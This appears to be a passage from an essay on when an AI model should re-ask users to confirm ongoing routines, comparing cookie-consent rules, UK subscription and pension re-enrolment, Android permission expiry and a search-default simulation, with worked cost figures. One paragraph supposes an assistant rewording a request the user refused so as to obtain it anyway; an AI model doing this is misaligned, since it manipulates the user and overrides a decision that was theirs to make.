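| Rule | Interval | If the person does nothing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| French guidance on cookies | Keep the visitor's answer for six months | Counts as refusal | Recommendation |
| EU proposal on repeat cookie requests | Wait at least six months after a refusal (Commission) or four (Council) | The refusal stands | Not yet law |
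| UK subscription reminders | One notice every six months, or before each less regular payment | The subscription continues | Planned for spring 2027, then brought forward |
| UK pension re-enrolment | About every three years | The employee is back in the pension | In force |
| Google's default contracts in the United States | At most one year | The contract ends | Court judgment of December 2025, which Google appealed |
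| Android app permissions | A few months without use | The permission lapses | In use |

The French data protection authority, CNIL, recommends keeping people's cookie choices for six months, according to a summary on JD Supra, though the period may vary with the type of cookie. It also advises sites not to ask on every visit. Under CNIL's consolidated recommendation (2026), any absence of consent counts as a refusal. Farronato and colleagues note that Italy and Sweden instead treat inaction as indecision. That makes it easier for a site to justify asking again soon.

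The European Commission proposed in November 2025 that a site that is refused consent should wait at least six months before asking again for the same purpose. The member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They shortened the wait to four months, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). The European Parliament had not adopted a position by late October, and negotiations can't begin until it does.

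Osborne Clarke asks what "the same purpose" will mean in practice. An assistant could exploit the same ambiguity. For example, after a user refuses to let it decline Friday meetings, it could offer to "protect your focus time at the end of the week", which is the same request in different words.

The Commission's plan would also have reduced the number of questions. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes a choice between one-click consent valid for six months and preferences saved in the browser or operating system. Rijo reports that the Council removed the requirement for sites to obey browser signals. Max Schrems of the privacy group noyb blames lobbying by the tracking industry for the change. The Council kept a limit on repeat requests but dropped the option closest to the one the cookie study found most valuable.

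The British subscription rules deal with people who agreed to a subscription and then forgot about it. The UK has an estimated 10 million unwanted active subscriptions, according to RPC's *UK Government responds to consultation on new subscription contracts regime*. Traders will have to send a reminder once in every six-month period, or before each renewal if payments are less regular, according to the law firm TLT. A reminder helps people who have forgotten, but it does less for those who keep putting off cancelling, because they still have to do it themselves.

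UK pension rules put more pressure on people who have said no. About every three years, employers must re-enrol eligible staff who left the pension scheme, and anyone who still doesn't want to save has to opt out again. This makes sense if many people left because they were temporarily short of money. The same approach would be hard to defend for an assistant that turned data sharing back on every three years, because the benefit would go to the company.

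The limit on Google's contracts requires companies, not users, to reconsider each year whether to keep Google as the default in their products. This is useful because a default can also persist through a contract that users never see.

Android removes sensitive permissions, such as access to the camera or location, from apps that people haven't opened for a few months. This test works well for apps but poorly for routines like the Friday one, which never goes unused because the assistant runs it every week. A comparable rule for routines would have to count the time since the *user* last did something about the routine, such as opening its settings or answering a question about it.

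The French guidance and the British rules both include six-month intervals. The model also gave six months for the $20 routine, but this is a coincidence because the model's figures are invented.

### Dates, changes, summaries and expiry

An assistant could ask again when something important changes, rather than at fixed intervals. It could also send a regular summary, or let the routine expire unless the user renews it.

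| Method | Most useful when | Main weakness | If the user ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question on a fixed date | Wishes change gradually | Usually arrives when nothing has changed | The assistant needs a rule set in advance |
| Question after a change in scope or stakes | An event makes the old answer doubtful | Misses changes the assistant can't detect | The new kind of action waits |
| Periodic summary | The user has many small routines | Easy to skim | Everything continues |
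| Expiry date | An unwanted routine could do serious harm | Ends some routines that people still want | The routine stops |

In the model, wishes change at a steady rate, but people often change their minds for a reason, such as a new job or a new manager. Suppose an assistant can detect the events behind three quarters of these changes and asks straight away after each one. It then needs regularly scheduled questions only for the remaining quarter. For the $20 routine, the best interval between scheduled questions doubles to a year, and the yearly cost falls from $2 to $1 before counting the extra questions. At 50 cents each, the extra questions are worth asking if there are fewer than two a year.

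For the $2,000 routine, the same calculation allows up to twenty extra questions a year. An assistant can therefore risk more false alarms when the stakes are higher, although twenty questions could also cause fatigue.

An assistant can detect some changes easily. It can catch a new tool by checking against what the user originally agreed to, and it can notice that it is about to decline someone's first invitation or that refusals have doubled since the spring. But it can't easily tell that a user has started to feel left out of Friday conversations, and changes like that are the best reason to keep asking occasionally on fixed dates.

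A summary can cover forty routines in one message. Apple's iPhone software similarly shows people, from time to time, a map of where an app has tracked them in the background and asks whether to continue. People learn much more from the map than they would from the name of the permission. Few people will read all forty items, so an assistant's summary should start with anything new or unusual.

If consent has an expiry date, the routine it allows ends even if nobody has noticed it. Osborne Clarke suggests that explicit expiry dates may be the safest way for businesses to manage consent, because they then know when to ask again. But a date set in advance can't reflect how the user feels when it arrives.

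### When the user doesn't answer

Any question can go unanswered, so the assistant has to know whether to continue or stop. Let p be the probability that a user who hasn't replied still wants the routine, and V the yearly value of the routine to someone who wants it. Judged by these costs and benefits alone, continuing is better if

p × V > (1 − p) × L

Suppose V is $60. If an unwanted routine costs $20 a year, the assistant should continue as long as there is more than a 25% chance that the user wants it. If it costs $2,000, the chance has to be above 97%, so the assistant should usually stop.

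The calculation assumes that both mistakes last equally long, but often they don't. If the assistant wrongly stops declining Friday meetings, the user will see invitations appear in the calendar and can restart the routine with a sentence. If it wrongly continues, the user may see only an empty afternoon and not notice the mistake, which is a reason to favour stopping.

Other routines should continue when the user doesn't reply. If a weekly backup of someone's files lapses because they missed a message, they may not find out until their laptop breaks. The assistant should keep the backup running and try to reach them some other way, without recording their silence as consent.

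If the user doesn't answer one reminder, the assistant could go back to the least intrusive version of the routine instead of ending it, such as marking Friday invitations as optional without declining them. It should also state in the question what will happen if the user doesn't reply, for example, "If you don't reply by Thursday, I'll leave new invitations for you to answer." Otherwise, many users may guess wrong about what ignoring the message will do, as they did with cookie banners.

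### Asking after a trial

When an assistant first asks about a routine after starting it, it may find that the user did not want the routine once they saw what it was like. Later, it asks to find out whether the user has changed their mind.

Allcott and colleagues used their model of the search-engine market to simulate how much the timing of a choice might matter. If Chrome asked people to choose a search engine when they first installed it, Bing's market share would rise by only 1.3 percentage points, because most people have little experience with Bing and underestimate it. Making Bing the default in every browser would raise its share by 39 points but leave the average user worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year, since many people who strongly prefer Google would stay with Bing.

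The researchers then combined the two policies. Browsers would start with Bing and show a choice screen after people had used it for a while. Google's share would fall by 15 points, and consumers would be about as well off as they are now. Asking later leads to a better-informed choice than asking immediately, and it lets many people leave a default they would otherwise have been stuck with.

This is a simulation based on an experiment with desktop users, and nobody has tried the policy on a whole market. The policy also requires people to start with an option that most of them like less. That is reasonable for a search engine they can replace in a minute, but a trial period is a poor way to find out whether someone minds having their private conversations used for training.

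The Friday routine suits a trial because, on the day of the offer, the user can only guess which meetings the assistant will decline. Suppose 30% of the people who type "sure" turn out not to want the routine, and an unwanted routine costs $20 a year. Each month's delay before the first question then costs 50 cents per user on average, as much as asking the question. The assistant should therefore ask as soon as the user has seen enough to judge, perhaps after four Fridays, and can then wait much longer before asking again.

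### The Friday routine

Under the illustrative figures, the assistant would ask about optional meetings about every six months after the first question. Declining the new manager's invitations could be as harmful as the $2,000 routine, which would mean asking every 18 days, but few people would want to confirm a calendar rule that often. It is simpler for the assistant to leave her invitations unanswered and tell the user about them.

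Suppose the user typed "sure" in early March. In early April, the assistant lists the meetings it has declined and asks which ones the user would have wanted to attend. The user picks out a monthly lunch with former colleagues, and the assistant makes an exception for it. In August, the new manager sends her first Friday invitation. The assistant leaves it in the calendar and asks how to handle her future requests.

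In October, six months after the April question, the assistant asks whether to continue the routine. It lists the most important meetings it has declined since April and explains that it will stop if the user doesn't reply. If the user ignores both this message and a reminder a week later, the assistant leaves new invitations in the calendar for the user to answer. A user who finds this tiresome can ask to be consulted once a year instead, though the assistant should still speak up when someone like the manager arrives.

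By November, eight months into the routine, the assistant has asked three questions. The user has spent 50 seconds on each, or two and a half minutes in total.
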